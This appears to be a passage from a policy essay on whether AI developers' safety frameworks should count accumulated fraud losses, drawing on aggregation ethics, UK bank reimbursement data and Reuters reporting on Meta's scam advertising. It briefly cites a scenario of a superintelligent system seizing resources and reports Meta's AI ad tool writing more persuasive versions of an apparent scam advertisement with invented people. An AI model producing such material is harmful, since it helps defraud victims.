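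These two figures show that even a low death rate would matter in a large fraud, but that the rate would have to be fairly high before deaths became the main harm. Neither is an estimate of what happens now. Depression and anxiety could add much more harm, because they can last for years and affect many more people than die.

Deaths among fraud victims would be as scattered as the financial losses. If 60 people killed themselves after separate scams by different gangs, the deaths would exceed California's threshold of 50, but the single-incident rule would probably exclude them too.

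### Should we add up small harms at all?

The calculations above add one person's loss to another's, but many philosophers think there are limits to this. The best-known argument for limits is T. M. Scanlon's transmitter-room case. Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think it should free him at once, however many millions are watching. But if we add up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would outweigh his pain. Hart notes that pure aggregation, the view that we should always add up harms like this, has the same result even when each small cost is only a fleeting itch.

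Alastair Norcross defended adding up small harms across people in a 1997 article about headaches and human lives. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept the higher limit because it saves millions of drivers a little time. If that is reasonable, many small benefits can outweigh some deaths. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) accepts an even starker conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

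The speed-limit argument is weaker than it looks because the drivers who save time also face the risk. Almost any of them could reasonably accept a tiny chance of death in exchange for a lifetime of faster journeys, whereas Jones gets nothing from the football. AI falls between these two cases. Most people who use it could also lose money to an AI-enabled scam, but older people with savings have more to lose and may use it less.

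In a talk on what he called the Triviality Problem, Derek Parfit argued against the belief that we can ignore very small effects. He imagined a million people who can each help the same million others, either by giving one of them an extra year of life or by giving all of them an extra minute. Giving the minutes does more good, even though a minute seems trivial, because if all the helpers do so, every recipient gets a million minutes, or nearly two years. The same arithmetic applies to harms, such as the pollution from each car in a city.

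Parfit made the point earlier about pain, in the Harmless Torturers case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The New Statesman describes a dial that runs from one to 1,000. In the old days, one torturer turned one victim's dial all the way up. Now, a thousand torturers each turn the dials of a thousand victims up by one. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them does anything wrong. In the talk, Parfit argued that pain can get worse without our noticing, just as the hour hand of a clock moves although we can't see it moving.

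AI developers resemble Parfit's torturers more closely than scammers do, although developers don't intend the harm. A gang that takes $40,000 from a pensioner does serious harm to someone who will notice. But suppose 20 companies each release a model that adds $1 to the expected yearly fraud losses of each of 100 million people. No one could detect any single model's effect on their risk, yet together the models would add $2 billion a year to expected losses. A developer that dismisses its contribution because it is small makes the mistake Parfit described.

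One offender could also do a tiny harm to a huge number of people, for instance by using an AI agent to take $10 from each of 100 million accounts. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, a chapter on self-defense, suggests that someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many people may, in some cases, be liable to be killed in the victims' defense. If that is even roughly right, a harm can be serious even when each victim's share is trivial.

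### The losses that partial aggregation would count

Some philosophers think we should add up harms across people in some cases but not others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgments that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before we save one from death, but should save one person from death before we spare any number of people a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both judgments by adding up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.

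This requires a way to decide which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve later proposed, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), that a person's claim counts if we could sympathize with them for putting it first. We can apply this test to a choice between preventing fraud and saving a life. Few people would blame someone with $200,000 for refusing to give up $160,000 to save a stranger, so the claim to keep it probably counts. Most would blame them for refusing to give up $1,000, and a loss of $40,000 is a hard case.

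Judging by the FTC's figures, dropping trivial claims would remove most victims but very little of the money. Fraud is therefore closer to the case of Voorhoeve's bedridden patients than to the viewers' annoyance. It also resembles a case in Parfit's reply to Scanlon (2017), in which doctors can give either one person 20 more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. Five years is less than 20 but not trivial, and Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably object to a principle that favored the one.

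A ruined fraud victim is like Jones in that their large loss is weighed against small benefits to many other people. For example, a company might release a model that makes life slightly more convenient for 100 million users but also helps scammers take a few thousand people's savings. Someone who rejects aggregation because of the transmitter room case should be suspicious of a cost-benefit test that lets those conveniences outweigh the victims' losses. The usual objection to adding up small harms can therefore support tighter controls on fraud.

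Patrick Tomlin argues that partial aggregation breaks plausible rules of consistency. Mann discusses this argument in *The relevance view* and defends the view. Partial aggregation also needs a cutoff, and any cutoff will treat two people with nearly equal losses very differently. A gang could exploit the cutoff by taking slightly less from more people.

The choice between these theories matters less for fraud than for headaches or dust specks. Under pure aggregation all the losses count, and under partial aggregation most of the money does. Only someone who thinks that even serious harms can't be added up across people would consider one death worse than any number of ruined households. They would have trouble explaining why a $1 billion loss should be a catastrophe, since money lost in a single incident also usually comes from many people.

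### Decisive and accumulative risk

Fraud may also matter because of its combined effect with other harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. For example, a superintelligent system might seize the resources people need to live. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse.

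Kasirzadeh argues against the common assumption that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, defines it that way, and not as "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission makes little difference but the total may do irreversible damage.

The argument is drawn from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place and spreads along the connections. Other disturbances amplify it, and once the system passes a threshold, a small further shock can change it completely. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, deepfakes have degraded public debate, criminals have exploited household devices to steal identities, automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025,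 and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people stop believing the authorities, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Fraud appears in this story mainly as a cause of distrust. Kasirzadeh writes that people have traditionally relied on personal trust in private messages and calls, and that imitations of trusted people now threaten this. When a scammer clones a daughter's voice to steal from her father, the damage goes beyond the stolen money if he stops believing real calls, including a real warning in an emergency.

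Kasirzadeh considers two objections, the first being that civilizations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This shows that a shock can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible. Vaccines, money and food also move through these connections, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

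The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations. That is a fair reason to study the subject, but it doesn't yet tell a developer what to measure, because Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later work. Without them, almost any harm could be counted as a step towards collapse, and a decade without a collapse would hardly count against the theory.

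A cyberattack that blacked out three continents would be a catastrophe even in a society with healthy institutions, so the scenario also fails to show that the earlier harms mattered. That would require comparing the same attack with and without those harms. They might turn a terrible month into a permanent collapse, or they might add only a little to the damage.

Harm that is large but not existential needs a more modest version of the argument. Kasirzadeh mentions one, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", but says little about it. It is easier to defend in one way, since nobody has to show that recovery would be impossible. The mechanism, however, is still interaction between harms and not simple addition. If n thefts of size ℓ have no effect on one another, the total harm is nℓ. If each pair of thefts also adds a small amount c, perhaps by making people trust one another less, then

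total harm = nℓ + c × n(n − 1)/2.

Suppose there are 25,000 thefts of $40,000 each, and c, the extra harm from each pair of thefts, is $1. The interactions then add about $312 million to the $1 billion stolen. With ten times as many thefts, they add about $31 billion to the $10 billion stolen. The value of c is invented, and real interactions wouldn't follow such a simple formula. But the example shows why a harm that looks manageable at one scale may not be at a larger one, and why last year's losses could be a poor guide to future harm if fraud grows.

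Kasirzadeh's theory therefore supports counting fraud as a catastrophic risk only if c is above zero, or if fraud makes some other system more fragile. A yearly loss of $20 billion doesn't establish either condition, because the thefts could ruin their victims without reducing anyone else's trust. Evidence for the accumulative view would have to come from outside the loss statistics, such as people ignoring genuine bank warnings after a wave of fake ones, or banks no longer being able to tell their customers from impostors.

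## Should safety frameworks count accumulated losses, and how could they?

OpenAI and Meta leave many lesser or more gradual harms to safety processes outside their frontier frameworks, and they could reasonably do the same with fraud. People can learn from fraud while it is happening. Withholding one model may achieve little if offenders have others. Banks, telephone companies and online platforms can block scams more directly than an AI developer can. A company that calls more harms catastrophic can also give less attention to each.

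### Learning from losses

A rule that can stop an AI model's release makes most sense when even one mistake could do too much harm, as with an engineered pandemic. There is usually more warning with fraud, so developers and banks can learn from early losses how to prevent later ones.

This works only if losses are reported quickly, and in the costliest scams they often aren't. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study of British bank-transfer fraud, cites evidence that investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to be reported. If a scammer had used Meta's Muse Spark to start an investment scam in April 2026, the victim might not report it until late 2027. By then Meta would be unable to recall the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it published in October 2026.

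Even when a victim complains quickly, the developer can rarely learn from the complaint which model the offender used. So learning from losses works much better for short scams, such as Squire's furniture fee, than for the long ones that cause most of the losses.

### Holding back one model

The point about substitutes is strong for text. Mai and colleagues found that how much help a criminal got depended most on the choice of model. The most and least helpful models were 4.82 points apart on the study's statistical scale, compared with a range of 2.86 for how the request was broken up and worded, and 0.35 for the type of criminal. A criminal whose request is refused therefore gains most by switching models, and one developer can't prevent that by withholding its own.

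But a framework also requires tests and safeguards, and withholding is only its last resort. The same study found that safeguards make a large difference, so a duty to build them for fraud would change what offenders get from the most popular services. It would also affect how developers test, because models gave more help when requests sounded innocent than when they were openly criminal. A developer that tests only openly criminal requests will think its model safer than it is.

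Another problem with the argument is that if every developer uses it, each can cite the others' models as a reason to do nothing. The company that releases the best open-weight model can't excuse itself this way, because its release creates the substitute that everyone else will cite.

### What happened when British banks had to pay

In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the bank transfer after being deceived about its recipient or purpose. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost equally. Before this rule, the receiving bank had much less reason to check whether its customer was a criminal.

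Frontier Economics, which the regulator hired to evaluate the policy, found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The policy applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms that stood to lose the most money improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. Some of that gap could be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, but the firms also said in interviews that the policy had made them tighten their controls.

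Payment firms also reimbursed victims for more of their losses, 65%, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because it leaves out payments the rule doesn't cover.

The rule costs payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Some offenders may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as international transfers, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and if scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

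For AI-enabled fraud, the gaps in this evidence matter more than the average. The evaluation couldn't measure investment scams because they surface too late, and the rule doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Yet investment scams make up about half of reported American fraud losses, and most of that money involves cryptocurrency. The evidence therefore shows that bank liability works for ordinary transfers, but not whether it works for the scams that cost Americans the most.

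It also leaves out the companies through which offenders find their victims. About 69% of British APP scams begin on online platforms, but these account for only 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts account for 12% of the scams and 31% of the money. Telecoms companies can block calls that imitate a bank's number, and platforms can remove fake profiles and advertisements, but neither has to share the cost of reimbursement. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 is broader, and its duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams can apply to banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms.

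### Meta's income from scam advertising

Platforms can block many scams, but they also earn money from them. In November 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's investigation of internal Meta documents, one of the prize-winning articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document, from late 2024, Meta projected that it would earn about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In another, it estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements with clear signs of fraud.

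According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold higher prices instead. In early 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million over six months.

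Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and that the higher prices were meant to make suspect advertisers less competitive. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) adds that the company had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements that year, and that user reports of them had fallen by more than half in 15 months. These figures show that Meta was acting against scams, but they are hard to interpret because removals also rise when scammers post more, and reports also fall when users stop bothering to make them.

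The $16 billion can't be compared with the FBI's loss figures because it is Meta's projected revenue, not victims' losses, and it includes revenue from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. The documents on advertiser verification are more useful here because they show Meta weighing a known remedy against its cost. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

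Taiwan did require verification, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements, which it attributes to its stricter rules as a whole. But Meta's system showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, and according to an internal document, the harm moved with them. Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from verified advertisers.

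British banks made their largest improvements after they became liable for losses, and Meta verified Taiwan's advertisers after the government threatened fines larger than Meta's profits there. Banks and platforms have stronger controls than AI developers do, but that is mainly a reason to place duties on banks and platforms. Where no such duties exist, a developer can't assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

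### Do other processes do the same work?

A broad definition of catastrophe could divert the few people who can test a model for dangerous biology, and executives may stop paying attention to warnings that arrive with every release. But testing for fraud needn't take many resources from biology testing. Squire's 1,200 simulated scams cost $18. Delaying a valuable model costs far more, so the concern about executives' attention is a better argument against halting releases over fraud than against testing for it.

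Assigning fraud to a process outside a company's safety framework matters less if that process involves similar work. For the risks in its framework, Meta tests the model before adding safeguards and tries to find the upper limit of what it can do. A senior executive then assigns a risk level. Meta promises to publish the results, the safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model, and to update the report after a major incident. Other risks go to Meta's wider governance, which includes a mandatory review of new launches. For those reviews, the framework doesn't promise published results or risk levels set in advance.

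Meta has included fraud on its list of catastrophic outcomes since February 2025, but its advertising business has not always treated scams as a serious risk. According to Reuters, the company classified scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem in 2022, and in 2023 its staff estimated that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages. By 2025, Meta had given scams the top score in an internal ranking of legal, financial and other risks to the company.

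Horwitz also tested Meta's advertising system in November 2025. He submitted an advertisement that promised a 10% weekly return, and Meta's AI tool offered ten new versions, some with invented people. One suggested text began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" A test of whether a model can run a long scam might not catch this, because the tool was making an advertisement more appealing, as it normally does.

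Staff who deal with abuse on platforms describe similar problems. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety* (2026), they said that AI was adding to the volume of harmful content in a field that was already underfunded and given low priority. Some called the present system a failure. People tend to think their own department needs more resources, but these staff would also handle the harms that frontier frameworks leave out.

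OpenAI's misuse investigations aren't comparable to its framework either, because they don't give the public a pre-release measure of how well a model can defraud people.

### The case for counting fraud

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers fraud in its first section on malicious use. It cites cases of executives authorizing transfers of millions to impostors, and a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Defenses have had mixed results. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

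This doesn't mean the report found fraud to be catastrophic, since it includes risks without implying that they are likely or severe. Most of its evidence on fake content comes from databases of individual incidents, and embarrassment often keeps victims and companies from reporting what happened. According to the report, the lack of systematic data makes it difficult to assess how much AI increases the overall risk.

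If developers leave fraud out because of that uncertainty, they will help preserve it. A company that excludes fraud has no duty under its framework to measure how much its models help scammers, and without those measurements it is harder to show that fraud belongs in the framework. This is the best argument for including fraud, because it holds even if the loss attributable to AI turns out to be small.

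Published critics' broader arguments support measuring accumulated harm. These include Etzioni's and Radsch's objections to OpenAI's decision on persuasion, Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and the idea of a threshold for expected harm. These arguments give much less support to stopping a release because last year's total harm was high.

### Britain's separate list of slow risks

The UK government already keeps sudden and slow risks on separate lists. Its *National Risk Register 2026* covers the most serious risks to the country, mainly acute ones, meaning events severe enough to need an emergency response. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the scenarios added this year include cyberattacks on water infrastructure and police systems.

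The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 longer-term challenges that erode the economy, communities, the way of life or national security, including climate change, antibiotic resistance, and "fraud and illicit finance". It cites an estimated 3.9 million fraud offenses in a year and warns that AI could make scams more numerous and convincing, but could also help detect them.

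The government judged that its usual method, which was designed for emergencies and combines a probability with an impact, works less well for risks that are always present. Officials instead gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how these chronic risks affect one another. A chronic risk can count because it makes a sudden one more likely, which is close to Kasirzadeh's argument, but the government can list a risk without predicting a collapse.

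The analysis is a useful but limited precedent for AI developers because it shows that a government can take fraud seriously without treating it as a single event. But it sets no level of loss at which anyone must act, and its examples of remedies may not represent current policy. It also gives different figures for how much money criminals launder in the UK each year, with probably hundreds of billions of pounds in one place and £87.9 billion in another.

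A separate list can also become a place to put risks that nobody wants to deal with. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, complained that the 2023 register left AI out of its acute risks, although AI could worsen accidents and cyberattacks. A later written parliamentary answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, described AI as a chronic risk and pointed to a separate government register that covers the full range of AI risks. Developers who kept a second list would need a rule for moving risks onto the main one and some duties for the risks that stay on the second.

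### A yearly cap

The simplest such rule would keep California's $1 billion threshold, drop the single-incident rule and count the loss attributable to AI over 12 months. By the formula used earlier, a third of the money lost in scams involving AI is attributable to it if AI multiplies takings by 1.5 (m = 1.5). The result for 2025 then depends on how many victims never report:

| Basis for 2025 | Loss in scams involving AI | Attributable loss | Over $1 billion? |
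| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to the FBI | $893 million | $298 million | No |
| Scaled up as in the FTC's low estimate for 2024 | $2.2 billion | $730 million | No |
| Consumer Federation's estimate | $6.3 billion | $2.1 billion | Yes |
| Scaled up as in the FTC's high estimate for 2024 | $13.7 billion | $4.6 billion | Yes |

Reported losses are below the cap, but the federation's estimate of actual losses is above it. Actual losses would pass the cap if they were more than about 3.4 times reported losses, or equivalently, if less than about 30% of the money lost in these scams appeared in complaints to the FBI. Nobody knows what share of large losses is reported.

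The FBI could supply the complaint data, and the FTC could estimate the reporting rate. An independent body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would be better placed than a developer to estimate m, since a developer would benefit from a low value. Even an honest estimate would be rough, and raising m from 1.1 to 1.5 makes the attributable loss about 3.7 times as large.

The count could also change without any change in crime. More complaints would mention AI if news reports made more victims suspect it, and fewer would if chatbots became harder to recognize. The cap also applies to the whole industry, so each company could argue that its own share was below $1 billion. For example, splitting the federation's $2.1 billion equally among ten developers gives $210 million each.

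Once losses were well above the cap, every developer would exceed it every year, no matter what they released. The cap can therefore show that a problem is large enough to deserve testing, but not which new model would make it worse.

### One operator or one model

An aggregation rule could instead add up the losses caused by one operator, much as some insurance policies group claims by their original cause. Reported AI-related losses for 2025 were too small for any operator to have passed $1 billion. By the federation's estimate, one operator would have had to cause about 16% of total losses to reach that amount.

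That would be a very large criminal business, though perhaps not an impossible one. Reuters reports that Meta has internally cited estimates that scam compounds cost consumers $63 billion a year worldwide. Meta also says that the compounds hold 300,000 scammers. These figures imply annual takings of about $210,000 per worker, so an operator would need nearly 4,800 workers to take $1 billion in a year. If only the attributable part counted and m were 1.5, it would need about 14,300. The 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues described in Myanmar would be far too small by itself.

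Advertising spending also gives some idea of the size of fraud operations. In 2025, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had together brought it $67 million a month. Over a year, that would average about $200 million per campaign. A campaign that spent that much and took five dollars from victims for every dollar of advertising would have caused $1 billion in losses. The documents give neither the victims' losses nor AI's part in them, so they show only that some operators work on a large scale.

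Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the police could trace payments to a common owner, and platforms could link advertising accounts. Offenders would respond by dividing their operations among seemingly unrelated companies. They already hide their identities well. Reuters found that the registered address of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, didn't exist. More than half of the company's advertisements broke the rules on deceptive practices.

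The rule could also add up all losses involving one AI model, whoever used it. With the federation's estimate and m = 1.5, a model would pass $1 billion if scams using it accounted for about 48% of the money lost to scams involving AI. This version comes closest to what a developer controls, but it needs data that don't exist, linking developers' records of what users typed to banks' records of what victims lost. Meta already exchanges information about scams with more than 50 financial institutions, and a similar arrangement could connect some AI accounts to losses. The PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use, which may show how well this kind of attribution works.

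Grouping losses by model would penalize popular models. A translation tool that millions of honest people use could exceed the threshold because many scammers use it too, even if it helped each of them very little. Counting only attributable loss would reduce that problem, but it would bring back the difficulty of estimating m. A developer could also split its total by renaming its models often, so the rule would have to cover whole families of models. A company that kept good records would find more fraud than one that kept none, so the rule would discourage record-keeping unless it required everyone to keep records. The rule couldn't work at all for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

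### A growth trigger

A trigger based on growth avoids part of the measurement problem. If victims report the same share of losses each year, that share cancels out when we compare one year with the next, so we don't need to know whether the true loss is three times the reported figure or 15 times.

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints for 2025, so it has no growth rate for them yet. Its figures for all internet crime show how such a trigger might have behaved:

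| Year | Growth in reported losses | Trigger at 25% | Trigger at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| 2022 | 49% | Yes | No |
| 2023 | 21% | No | No |
| 2024 | 33% | Yes | No |
| 2025 | 26% | Yes | No |

A 50% trigger would have gone off before the release of ChatGPT but not since. A 25% trigger would have gone off in four years out of five, including two in which chatbots could have had almost no effect on losses. Total losses are therefore a poor basis for a rule about AI. AI-related losses would be better, although the number of complaints that mention AI may grow simply because more people have heard of it.

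The choice of dates can also reverse the result. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded more APP scam claims in 2025, while Frontier Economics found that losses had fallen. UK Finance counts claims when banks close them, so its 2025 figures include investment scams that happened years earlier. Frontier Economics counts each scam when it happened. Both methods are valid, but only UK Finance's would set off the trigger. According to the UK National Crime Agency's *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026), the overall threat probably grew between 2023 and 2025.

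Companies could manipulate the trigger if it relied on what they chose to publish. When Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Reuters reports that one aim was to make such content "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone denies that this was misleading, saying that the advertisements were removed from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. Even so, the regulators' searches gave them a better impression of Meta's advertisements than a random sample would have.

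Losses could also grow steadily at a rate just below the limit. At 45% a year, the $893 million in AI-related losses would reach $5.7 billion after five years without setting off a 50% trigger. In very small categories, the trigger could go off too easily, since a few large complaints can double the total. A rule could deal with both problems by applying only when AI-related losses exceed $500 million and have at least doubled in two years. Developers would then have to test their next models for fraud and publish the results. The 2025 figure is already above that minimum, but the FBI won't be able to check for doubling until it has counted the complaints for 2027.
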